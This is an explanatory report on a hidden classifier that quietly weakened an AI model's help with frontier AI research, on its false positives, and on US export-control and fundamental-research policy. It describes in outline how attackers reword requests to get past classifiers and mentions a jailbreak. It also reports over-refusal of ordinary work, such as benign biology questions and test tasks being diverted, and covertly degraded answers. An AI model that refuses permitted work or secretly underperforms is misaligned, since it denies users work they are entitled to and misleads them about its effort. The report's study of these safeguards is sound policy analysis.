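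In a statement to developers, which appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limit. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, it said, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. Any company or agency that filters AI research will face the same choice between a visible safeguard and a hidden one.

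The argument is that an attacker learns from every notice that the last attempt failed, and can then reword the request, try again, and keep whatever gets through. A computer can do this thousands of times, and the UK AI Security Institute has published an automated method that finds ways past classifiers using only whether each attempt was flagged. To withstand this, the developer has to block the rewordings and a margin of similar requests, many of which will be innocent. If the filter gives no notice, the attacker has much less information, and the developer can leave the margin out.

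Attackers probe Fable 5's safeguards. In June, a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting past those safeguards, led to US export controls on the model. Fable 5 was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

Notifying users of a refusal helps attackers, but it also lets honest users complain when Claude refuses a harmless request, and the developer can use those complaints to correct the classifier. When the filter is hidden, users don't complain about particular errors because they don't know about them. The developer can still look for mistakes in its own records, but it has to recognise them without hearing what the user was trying to do.

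A hidden filter also may not fool its intended targets for long. Anthropic had announced that the filter existed, so a well-funded competitor could give the same tasks to several models and look for suspicious weaknesses. This would be harder than reading a notice, especially for someone who had never seen the full-strength model do the work, but a large company could afford the investigation, unlike a university group.

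The visible filter is better for safety researchers even if it makes more mistakes, because they can see when Opus wrote part of the code. They can then throw that part away, rewrite it or use another company's model. If they knew only that some answers might be bad, they would have to check all of them.

The limits produced false positives, as Anthropic had expected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson warned users they might see more of them as Anthropic refined the classifiers. One user soon reported that Fable had handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which is not frontier development. The revised system card describes the filter as narrow but no longer gives the estimate of 0.03%.

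### Whom did the limit protect?

Many critics did not believe that the limit was about safety. As evidence, Lambert noted that Anthropic was open about its filters for hacking and biology but hid the one that applied to its rivals' work. Lambert asked why requests about AI research did not get a classifier like the others, and two days later Anthropic added one. Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but did not think it had restored trust.

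Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his suggestion that the company with the leading model should instead stop using it for frontier work, while everyone else should have access. Howard thought the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but a rival could advance it by using the leading model to build a better one.

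But Howard was right about the asymmetry. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the examples in the system card include investigating a new way to steer a model and strengthening an evaluation pipeline. This looks very much like the work that outside safety researchers were afraid to give to Fable 5. So in practice, Anthropic's limit exempted its own researchers.

People with no competing model to sell also criticised the limit. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that it would hurt people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman notes that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also criticised it. Ball's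 point should worry those experts most, because other limits on AI-assisted AI development will need public trust, and people will trust them less if they think the first ones had a commercial motive.

Anthropic answered that its ban on using Claude to build competing systems is standard in the industry, and that the limit does not affect most coding or machine-learning work. It also gave a reason that is not in section 1.5. It said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that gets the most out of them, and that it did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

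These reasons would justify different rules. If the danger is that careless developers will build powerful models, the limit should exempt developers with good safeguards. If the aim is to enforce the terms of service, it should exempt a university laboratory that has nothing to sell. A national security rule would depend on who the user is and where they work. The classifier sorts requests by topic, so it cannot make these distinctions and treats a careful American academic the same as a foreign chip company.

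I doubt anyone outside Anthropic could determine its motive from the rule alone, because the companies it regards as dangerous are largely its competitors. Exempting independent interpretability researchers and evaluators from the limits would have done little harm to Anthropic's business and made the safety explanation easier to believe. But the hurry to release the model could explain the lack of an exemption as well as a commercial motive can.

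### How many safety requests would a filter stop?

Even a fairly accurate filter can stop more safety research than frontier development. Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 concern frontier development and 10,000 concern safety research. These numbers are invented, but the requests the developer wants to stop are probably rare. If the filter catches 95% of the frontier requests and wrongly flags 1% of the safety requests, it stops 95 frontier requests and 100 safety requests.

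So the filter handles 99% of the safety requests correctly, and yet safety research makes up more than half of what it stops in these two groups. The outcome changes a great deal with the error rate:

| Safety requests wrongly flagged | Frontier requests stopped | Safety requests stopped | Safety research as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 1% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
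| 3% | 95 | 300 | 76% |
| 10% | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |

The two counts are equal at an error rate of 0.95%. They also depend on how rare requests about frontier development are. If there were 1,000 such requests, the original filter would stop 950 of them, and the 100 safety requests would be less than a tenth of all the requests it stopped.

The table keeps the catch rate fixed, although in practice it tends to rise with the error rate. A wider filter might catch 99% of the frontier requests and wrongly flag 3% of the safety requests. It would stop 4 more frontier requests than before and 200 more safety requests, or 50 safety requests for each extra frontier request. That may be worthwhile if one of the four would have helped a reckless company finish a dangerous model, but it isn't if all four were debugging questions that another company's model would have answered.

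Anthropic's estimate that its filter affected 0.03% of traffic doesn't show how often the filter was wrong when it acted. If the first filter also wrongly flagged 0.01% of the other 989,900 requests, it would make 99 more stops, for a total of 294, or just under 0.03% of traffic. About two thirds of those stops would be mistakes.

Error rates per request also understate the effect on people who use agents, because an agent may make dozens of requests in one job. If each request has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a job with 50 requests has about a 40% chance of at least one. At 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. Real errors are not independent, because some projects will set off the filter repeatedly and others never will. Fewer jobs would therefore be affected than in this calculation, but some of those would be badly disrupted.

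The one real measurement of how often long jobs run into filters comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on average, and Mythos 5 scored 88%. The refusals could have come from any of Fable's safety filters, and some tasks may have reasonably looked like hacking. The 20.9% is therefore not the development filter's error rate, but it does show that the filters often interrupted ordinary test tasks.

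### Do models refuse safety research?

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, so a cautious model might decline to help with research on deception even if a filter allows it.

Anthropic tests whether its models refuse to help with safety research by giving them single requests for help with code, each with a clear application to AI safety, and counting the refusals. Mythos 5 refused less often than any other model the company had tested. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than all the older models. This is good evidence that the models' own caution was becoming less of an obstacle for safety researchers, at least when the researchers explain what their requests are for.

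The test is much weaker evidence about the development filter. Each test request made its safety purpose clear, while a researcher in the middle of a long session may ask only for a faster training loop. The test also seems to date from before the limit became visible, since the system card's list of revisions mentions no new run. At that time Fable 5 answered requests about frontier development badly instead of refusing them, so a count of refusals would record the bad answers as help.

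A better test would give the filtered and unfiltered models the same long safety projects, stating the purpose of some but not others. It would compare the quality of the finished work as well as the number of refusals. Anthropic could easily run this test because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model.

### How Anthropic narrowed its biology filter

Fable 5's biology filter gives some idea of how much an early filter can overreach. The day after the release, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. A day later, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

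Larger corrections took two months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, reports that a new version of the filter cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model, by about 85% in the company's tests. With the better filter, Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the requests that the old one had diverted, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

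Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch, because it thought that blocking too little could be catastrophic and that a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The development filter started out narrow, so there is no reason to think that 85% of its stops were unnecessary too. But the biology case shows that a company in a hurry will accept a very large number of false positives if it is worried enough about letting dangerous requests through.

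Correcting the classifier took considerable work. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It then asked a range of experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The retrained classifier continued to block professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same experiment can help develop a medicine or a weapon.

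Anthropic could do the same for safety research, but the first step would be harder. A question about a blood test is easy to tell from one about making a virus more infectious, but a harmless request about a training pipeline may be worded identically to a worrying one. Anthropic also faces less commercial pressure to fix the problem, since far more customers ask about their health than about interpretability.

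### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, lists biology and cybersecurity as examples of fields with extra safeguards. That wording leaves open whether the model still has a filter on frontier AI development. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin but let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It reports fewer false positives there than Fable 5 had at launch.

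Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. It also has a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, whose safeguards are looser "primarily in biology and cybersecurity" (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A team that studies how AI could help to make a pathogen might qualify for the first, but neither programme's description covers a team that studies why models deceive people or one that needs a pretraining pipeline for an alignment experiment.

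A few safety organisations have closer access by individual agreement. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic chooses evaluators for their expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company. The evaluators are there to check Anthropic's own models and safety practices, so the arrangement does little to help a university researcher who wants to use Claude on a different question.

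## How did the United States come to leave fundamental research uncontrolled?

Since 1985, US policy has been to leave the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish, unrestricted unless the government classifies them. The policy came out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science and began applying export rules to conferences and foreign visitors.

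### Export rules at scientific meetings

The government had long classified documents and required licences to export sensitive equipment, but neither practice affected much university science. By 1980 some officials doubted these controls were enough. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), they believed that the American lead in some military technologies was shrinking and that more of the important technologies had both civilian and military uses. Companies paid for much of the research on microelectronics and robots for civilian purposes, so the government could not control the results through its own research contracts.

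In early 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Commerce Department demanded an export licence for an American Vacuum Society conference on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data. The society had to "disinvite" several scientists from the Soviet bloc. That autumn, FBI agents questioned the organisers of another of the society's meetings about whether it was open. The Commerce Department counted a meeting as open if anyone could attend and the speakers had published their material or were going to. The society was publishing the proceedings, so the meeting went ahead.

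The department also warned Cornell University about an Eastern European who was due to visit its electrical engineers. Cornell would have to guarantee that the visitor heard only information that was already public, and would need a licence to discuss any research sponsored by the government or industry. As Physics Today reported, Cornell thought these conditions would be hard to enforce and unfair to the visitor, so it withdrew the invitation.

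In January 1982, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, deputy director of the CIA, told the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that scientists' wish to publish freely would inevitably clash with the government's need to protect some information. He wanted researchers in sensitive fields to let the government review their papers before publication, as some cryptographers had already agreed to do, and warned that Congress might otherwise impose something stricter.

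The worst confrontation came that August in San Diego, at a symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE) that drew scientists from 30 countries. Hours before it opened, the Commerce Department warned the organisers by telegram that some talks might break export rules. Defense Department representatives then summoned speakers to a hotel room and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether they had clearance for their papers. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* quotes an engineer whom nobody had told to withdraw any papers, but who thought about the penalties and "was scared enough to pull them".

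Early reports said the speakers withdrew about 100 papers, but by June 1983 Physics Today put the number at more than 150 out of 626. The department had paid for the work but had not classified any of it. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) reports that Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to drop two papers on atmospheric physics. Sakai said that everything in them came from either the open literature or his group's own experiments.

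The Defense Department replied that four Soviet scientists were attending and that most of the papers would have helped them design military equipment. Its spokesman said the speakers therefore needed licences under ITAR, the export rules for military items, and that the warning came late because many of them had submitted their papers only two or three weeks before the meeting. The department may have read the rules fairly, but speakers who had prepared unclassified talks had little reason to expect trouble and no time to apply for a licence after the warning.

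The controls could also miss the technology they were meant to protect. In February 1983, speakers at a New Orleans meeting cancelled a session on military uses of optical fibres after an Army command labelled one of the papers sensitive. Yet the command did not complain about a Hughes Aircraft fibre-optic system that could have guided an antitank missile and was on display in the nearby exhibit hall throughout the meeting.

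### What the Corson panel found

Meanwhile, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had set up a panel to study the problem. Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, chaired it, and its 1982 report is usually called the Corson report.

The panel agreed with officials that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of American technology and that some of these losses had damaged national security. But when it examined the cases in which the United States had lost critical military technology, officials showed it no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The Soviets had gained much more by buying equipment legally, spying, dealing with companies that broke trade laws, and acquiring goods through other countries.

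This is fairly strong evidence, because officials who wanted tighter controls had a strong reason to produce an example if they had one. It is weaker evidence about gradual losses. The National Academies panel accepted that published basic research had strengthened Soviet science, but thought little of this would reach Soviet weapons soon. Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and secrecy kept them apart from the researchers who could best understand American papers.

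The panel worried more about know-how, the practical skill of making something work. A published paper might explain the physics of a microchip but not how to manufacture it. Visitors could learn that by working in a laboratory for months, and university research in fields such as microelectronics was moving closer to manufacturing. A long visit could therefore be more dangerous than a conference talk.

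The panel's main argument for openness was "security by accomplishment", the idea that the United States could stay ahead by learning faster rather than by hiding what it knew. Open publication helps researchers find mistakes and build on each other's work, and restrictions might drive the best scientists and students out of the fields that the military most needed. As an example, the panel said that the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s had led to American superiority in electronics and computers. This is a good example, though the panel could not know how the industry would have developed under tighter controls.

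The panel recommended leaving university research free of restrictions unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

- it is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application;
- it has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual use and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
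- the United States is the only source of information about it, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the government could classify the research if it would clearly lead to military products soon. Research that met the criteria but did not justify classification fell into a small "grey area", where the government could write limited restrictions into its research contracts. It could bar citizens of designated countries from working directly on the project. It could also take 60 days to comment on a manuscript that the researcher had also sent to a publisher, but could not order changes. The panel also wanted officials to keep count of these restrictions, and not to apply the export rules to grey-area research that the government funded at universities.

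### Why the grey area disappeared

The agencies could not agree on which research belonged in the grey area. In December 1982, the White House asked officials from seven departments and several other agencies to clarify the policy. They met up to three times a week, often for seven or eight hours, and wrote seven drafts, none of which won full agreement. The White House disbanded the group in late February 1983 and ordered a wider study.

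The obvious guide was the Militarily Critical Technologies List, but it ran to about 700 pages, and some of the people who had to follow it could not read the classified part. The topics the Pentagon considered sensitive at the time included supercomputers, infrared fibres and several uses of artificial intelligence, such as interpreting photographs and planning targets. The panel had imagined the grey area as a few exceptional projects, but officials working from a list like this could have put much of modern engineering in it.

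Universities could also refuse the work. Some had already declined to join a $225 million Pentagon programme on very fast microchips because it restricted publication and the participation of foreigners. In April 1983, a forum of university presidents and Pentagon officials endorsed the panel's approach, with restrictions set out in contracts. But the two sides disagreed over who would make the final decision on publication. A 1984 Pentagon draft would have let officials block papers from some sensitive but unclassified projects, and the presidents of Stanford, MIT and the California Institute of Technology warned that their universities would probably turn down such projects. The Pentagon needed their scientists, and by autumn it had abandoned the idea for fundamental research.

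The middle category survived elsewhere. The Department of Defense's *DODD 5230.25*, a directive issued in November 1984, let American contractors obtain certain unclassified but export-controlled technical data if they first certified that they met the department's conditions. Some meetings also began to exclude foreigners. A list in the National Academies' records includes two universities' short courses on metal composites, which were open only to US citizens. These restrictions were mostly in fields close to manufacturing, where the panel had expected the real danger.

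### The 1985 directive

President Reagan set the policy for fundamental research on September 21, 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results usually stay private for commercial or security reasons.

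Under this definition, a study of lasers is fundamental if the laboratory would normally publish it, even if the results might interest a weapons designer. An official can therefore apply the definition without having to predict, as the Corson criteria would have required, what a foreign army might do with the paper.

Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government controls it by classifying it. The funding agency has to consider whether classification is needed before it awards a grant, and review its grants periodically afterwards. Researchers would then usually know before they began whether their work was restricted, unlike the speakers in San Diego.

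The directive allows restrictions that US statutes provide for, and such statutes already existed. The Atomic Energy Act controls information about nuclear weapons, the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep patent applications secret, and the Arms Export Control Act is the legal basis for ITAR, which the Pentagon had used in San Diego. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, soon warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

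Universities used the directive to resist new restrictions. When the Commerce Department later proposed new wording for its export rules, the Council on Governmental Relations, an organisation of research universities, objected that one phrase broke the promise to control fundamental research only if it was classified. *Militarily Critical Technologies List* reports that a lawyer for Hewlett-Packard also objected to a clause on company research because it made an exception for unexplained "national security considerations". An exception that vague would have restored the grey area without defining which research fell into it.

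However, NSDD-189 is only a presidential policy, so a later president can replace it and Congress can override it by law. It would not block a statute like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

### How the policy has lasted

The directive has stayed in force since the Soviet Union collapsed. On November 1, 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, wrote in a letter that the directive would remain in effect while the administration reviewed its export controls.

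Fear of bioterrorism then revived the idea of controls short of classification. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006) described several options for Congress. Scientists could agree on rules among themselves, journals could screen papers for dangerous information, or funding agencies could require a review before they paid for research or before it was published. Agency review would bring back much of what the universities had rejected in 1984.

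The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in a 2010 memorandum by Ashton Carter, then its head of acquisition. The department would not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute, regulation or executive order required it. The original policy made an exception only for statutes. The 2010 promise is slightly weaker because officials can write a regulation or an executive order without a new vote in Congress.

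By 2019, the main concern was China. The National Science Foundation asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether openness was still safe. JASON found problems with foreign influence, but thought that universities and agencies could deal with many of them by requiring researchers to disclose their foreign commitments. It recommended reaffirming NSDD-189 and advised against using labels for sensitive unclassified information to restrict areas of fundamental research.

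Since then the government has restricted who may take part in the research it funds. The most forceful case for these restrictions is *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee found about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. More than 700 of them had partners linked to China's defence research and industry. The committee rejected the view, which it attributed to some people at the Pentagon, that research should stay open simply because it is fundamental.

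The committee's count shows how common these partnerships were, but not how much China learned from them beyond what was in the published papers. The committee's case studies are more relevant. In one, Americans did fundamental research on nitrogen with a Chinese laboratory, and the work allegedly contributed to powerful explosives and to China's nuclear weapons programme. The Corson panel was confident that basic research seldom contributes to an adversary's weapons in the near term. If the allegation is right, that may not hold for China, which deliberately links its civilian and military research.

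The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, responded by barring fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies and ordering more checks on the awards it makes (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). Congress had already gone further. According to AAU, an association of research universities, the defence authorisation act for 2025 prohibits Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed institutions, and the 2026 act extends the limits on such collaboration. The National Science Foundation plans a similar ban on using its money for work with listed entities, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026).

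The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, supports measures of this kind while promising to keep American research open. As the agencies and AAU describe them, none of these measures withdraws NSDD-189 or requires scientists to get a paper approved before publication. An American professor can still publish a result that Chinese weapons designers will read, but may lose federal money for working with those designers to produce it. This funding restriction is close to the first restriction that the Corson panel would have allowed in its grey area, except that it depends on the partner's institution instead of citizenship and is not confined to a few technologies.

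### One line or a middle category?

Classification burdens the government as well as researchers. Officials have to decide that particular information needs protection, and most universities will not do classified work, so the government may lose the researchers it wanted. This discourages officials from controlling research merely because it sounds sensitive. They have much less reason to hold back when they can use a middle category between classified and open. In San Diego, scientists withdrew unclassified papers because of two questions asked in a hotel room.

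A single line between classified and unrestricted research leaves no option for work that is too dangerous for one category but not dangerous enough for the other. A paper on making a virus spread more easily might be too dangerous to publish in full, but classifying the whole project could prevent public health researchers from using the findings. With a short review, one method could be removed and the rest left in. The Corson panel's version of review was limited enough to allow this. It had a deadline, no power to order changes, and a public sponsor that had agreed to the terms in advance.

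But the 1984 draft added to that version a power to block papers, and the best available guide to what the middle category would contain was a 700-page list. The history therefore supports a single line, with no middle category, more strongly for publication than for participation, where a partner can pick up know-how that never appears in a paper. A middle category might still work if a law set its deadlines and kept its list of subjects short, though the United States has never tried this for fundamental research.

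### Where AI differs from the science of 1985

NSDD-189 covers federally funded research, and an agency can decide whether to classify a project before paying for it. But companies fund most of the research on leading AI models. Classification normally applies to information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned, so officials could not simply classify a training method that a company had developed with its own money. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argues more broadly that AI, global competition and large private investment now require a redesign of federal research funding, according to AIP's *White House science vision puts individuals before institutions*.

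University scientists also ordinarily published their results, as the definition requires. An alignment study at a university would usually meet the definition, but the same study inside an AI company might not, because the company may keep the result private to protect its products or avoid helping competitors. An exemption copied from NSDD-189 could therefore leave out many of the safety researchers with the best access to new models, even if their work was harmless.

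The Corson criteria also depended on a known adversary. Officials could ask whether a technology would help the Soviet Union and whether the Soviets could get it elsewhere. Some limits on AI are aimed at a foreign rival, but neither question helps with recursive self-improvement, which would be as dangerous at home as abroad.

The panel argued for security by accomplishment, meaning that the United States would be safer if its science advanced quickly. But people who want to limit AI-assisted AI development think that faster progress is itself the danger, at least until safety research catches up. They could accept the panel's argument about a better way to detect deception in a model, but not about a training method that made the same model much more capable.

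## What does the fundamental research exclusion cover, and where does it stop?

The fundamental research exclusion lets researchers share their results without an export licence if they intend to publish them and remain free to do so. It turns the policy President Reagan set in 1985 into binding rules. It does not cover the tools, data or equipment researchers use to get the results, and a laboratory can lose it by signing a contract that restricts publication.

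### The tests in the EAR

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR. The exclusion is in section 734.8, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, which has had its present form since 2016. "Technology" here means information, such as a design or a method, rather than a machine.

The exclusion covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must intend to publish, and they must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Results that meet these conditions are "not subject to the EAR", however dangerous they are, so the researchers need no licence under those rules to share them with a foreign colleague.

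The exclusion covers results that arise during the research, even before publication, so a professor can review new data with a visiting scientist from abroad. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it.

Companies and agencies that sponsor research often want to read the papers before publication. Researchers can agree to this for a few purposes without losing the exclusion. A sponsor may check that a paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. A reviewer may also check that publication wouldn't compromise patent rights, as long as the delay is temporary. Scientists who work for a federal agency or a federally funded research centre may go through their employer's own review system.

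If a sponsor could delete any conclusion it disliked, the researchers would not be free to publish, and the exclusion would not cover what the sponsor could delete. The results qualify once all the restrictions have expired or the sponsor has lifted them. It is less clear whether one restriction disqualifies a whole project. Under section 734.8, results count as intended for publication "to the extent that" the researchers are free to publish them, which suggests that a restriction on one dataset does not affect the rest. But BIS defines fundamental research as work for which the researchers have accepted no such restrictions, so a cautious university lawyer would not rely on that reading.

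Parts of a safety research project could easily fall outside the exclusion. For example, Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment of the company. Redacting figures that Anthropic had supplied would resemble the review that the EAR allows. But if Anthropic removed one of METR's own methods or conclusions, METR was not free to publish that part, and the exclusion would not cover it.

Government funding can come with conditions, such as a right to withhold permission to publish or a ban on foreign participants. Under the EAR, the results can still qualify for the exclusion, but only after the researchers have met those conditions and are free to publish. A general reminder in a grant that export laws exist is not such a condition.

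### Who can use the ITAR version

ITAR, which covers military items, controls "technical data", and its definition of that term excludes information in the public domain. The public domain includes fundamental research. According to AUECO, an association of university export control officers, people commonly take this to mean that ITAR does not control the results of such research.

ITAR limits the fundamental research exclusion to work at "accredited institutions of higher learning" in the United States, according to the text on the regulations site CustomsMobile. The EAR definition doesn't depend on the institution or the country, and its notes mention companies. A company laboratory or an independent nonprofit can therefore do fundamental research under the EAR. Under ITAR, its results would need another route into the public domain, such as an open conference in the United States or a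 government-approved release. ITAR's list of routes includes newsstands and second-class mail, but not websites.

ITAR is also stricter about contracts. Under the definition that Oklahoma State University quotes, university research no longer counts as fundamental research if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions" on publishing the results, or if the government funds the research and specific access and dissemination controls apply to the results. Unlike the EAR, the definition doesn't list permitted reviews.

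Few alignment projects involve military technical data, so the EAR matters more to safety researchers. But ITAR shows the risk of basing an exemption on the type of institution. A safety exemption limited to accredited universities would be easy to administer, but it would leave out METR and every safety team at an AI company.

University staff are often told that the exclusion is narrower than it is under the EAR. The University of Hawaii describes the exclusion under both sets of rules as covering research at an accredited institution in the United States. University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns staff that the exclusion does not cover research conducted abroad. This advice is sensible for a university that must follow both sets of rules, but a researcher who relies on it may ask for permission that the EAR does not require.

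### Results are free, but tools are not

The exclusion does not apply to controlled technology or software that researchers receive to do their work. This limit, in the first note to section 734.8, is the one researchers most often miss. The University of Hawaii calls information from a sponsor "input data" and the results "output data", and warns that access to the input data may be limited to US persons even when anyone may see the output.

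Equipment stays controlled too. A physicist can publish a paper about a controlled laser, but still needs any licence the EAR requires to ship the laser to a co-author. ITAR also still controls defence services, such as training a foreign army to use a weapon. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) tells its staff that the exclusion applies "to technical data only". The University of South Florida points out that the exclusion also doesn't permit research with parties the government has barred, or transactions with embargoed countries.

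This distinction suits export controls because a licence can't keep foreigners from reading a published paper, but they don't get the laser by reading about it.

A laboratory can also lose the exclusion by agreeing to a clause that limits the citizenship of team members, which LBNL treats in the same way as a sponsor's right to approve publications. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that restricting foreign nationals on a project to satisfy a sponsor can destroy the exclusion and expose both the investigator and the university to penalties. This mistake is easy to make because keeping foreigners off a sensitive project looks cautious, but doing so may remove the legal reason the project didn't need that restriction.

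### Information that is already public

The EAR treats published information separately, in section 734.7. If a company publishes the design of a commercial product, the design is generally no longer subject to the EAR, even though it was never fundamental research. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the section also lets authors send work intended for publication to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, the organisers of open conferences and other researchers doing fundamental research.

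Some encryption software stays under export controls even after it is published, unless it meets extra conditions. Since 2020, certain computer files for making guns have also stayed controlled, even when anyone can download them from the internet. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) describes these as files that are ready to go into a machine tool or a 3D printer and produce a firearm or its frame.

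A person can use such a file without understanding it. Likewise, someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without knowing how it works. So when BIS wrote its first controls on AI models, it had a precedent for restricting weights even after they were published.

### An interpretability project under the EAR

Suppose a team at an American university studies an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The team uses a second, restricted AI model to search the open one for features, the internal patterns that interpretability researchers study. A company pays for the work and supplies some confidential data. The team publishes a paper and part of its code but keeps the rest of the code private.

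| Part of the project | Status under the EAR |
|---|---|
| The open-weight model | Free, because its developer has published it |
| The restricted model | Keeps any controls it already had |
| The features and the draft paper | Free, if the sponsor cannot block publication |
| The code that the team releases | Free |
| The code that the team keeps private | Subject to the EAR |
| The sponsor's confidential data | Keeps any controls it already had |

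Whether the exclusion covers a team's findings depends on the sponsor's contract. If the sponsor has 60 days to look for patentable inventions and its own confidential data, the team keeps the exclusion. If the sponsor can reject any finding that makes its products look unsafe, the team loses the exclusion for at least those findings, which are probably the most important ones for safety.

The private code loses its protection when the team decides not to publish it, because Section 734.8 covers software only while the researchers intend to publish it. The code can then become subject to the EAR even though it hasn't changed. Being subject to the EAR doesn't necessarily mean the team needs a licence. That depends on what the code does, where it is going and who will use it. Ordinary code for finding features would need no licence for most destinations.

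The exclusion helps less with the restricted model. If the team uses the model over the internet, it never receives the weights, and the obstacle is more likely to be the company's terms of service or a classifier like the one on Fable 5. The exclusion doesn't help with either, because it removes a government licence requirement and doesn't oblige a company to serve anyone. If the sponsor gives the team a copy of the weights and the government controls their export, the team can send its findings to a co-author in India but may need a licence to send the weights.

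A right to publish the findings would also be no defence under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act if the restricted model had one of the banned traits.

### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS applied the distinction between published and unpublished work to AI in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have created the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

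The rule covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. A developer would have needed a licence to export such weights anywhere. BIS would normally have refused one, except for exports to 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in the United States or in any of those partners could also have used a licence exception if they met its conditions.

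BIS chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Other developers can often find or work out the architecture and supporting code, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Someone who steals the weights can copy them anywhere and more easily remove the model's safeguards. The new control did not necessarily cover the architecture and supporting code, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) noted, so an interpretability team's private code would probably have stayed outside it.

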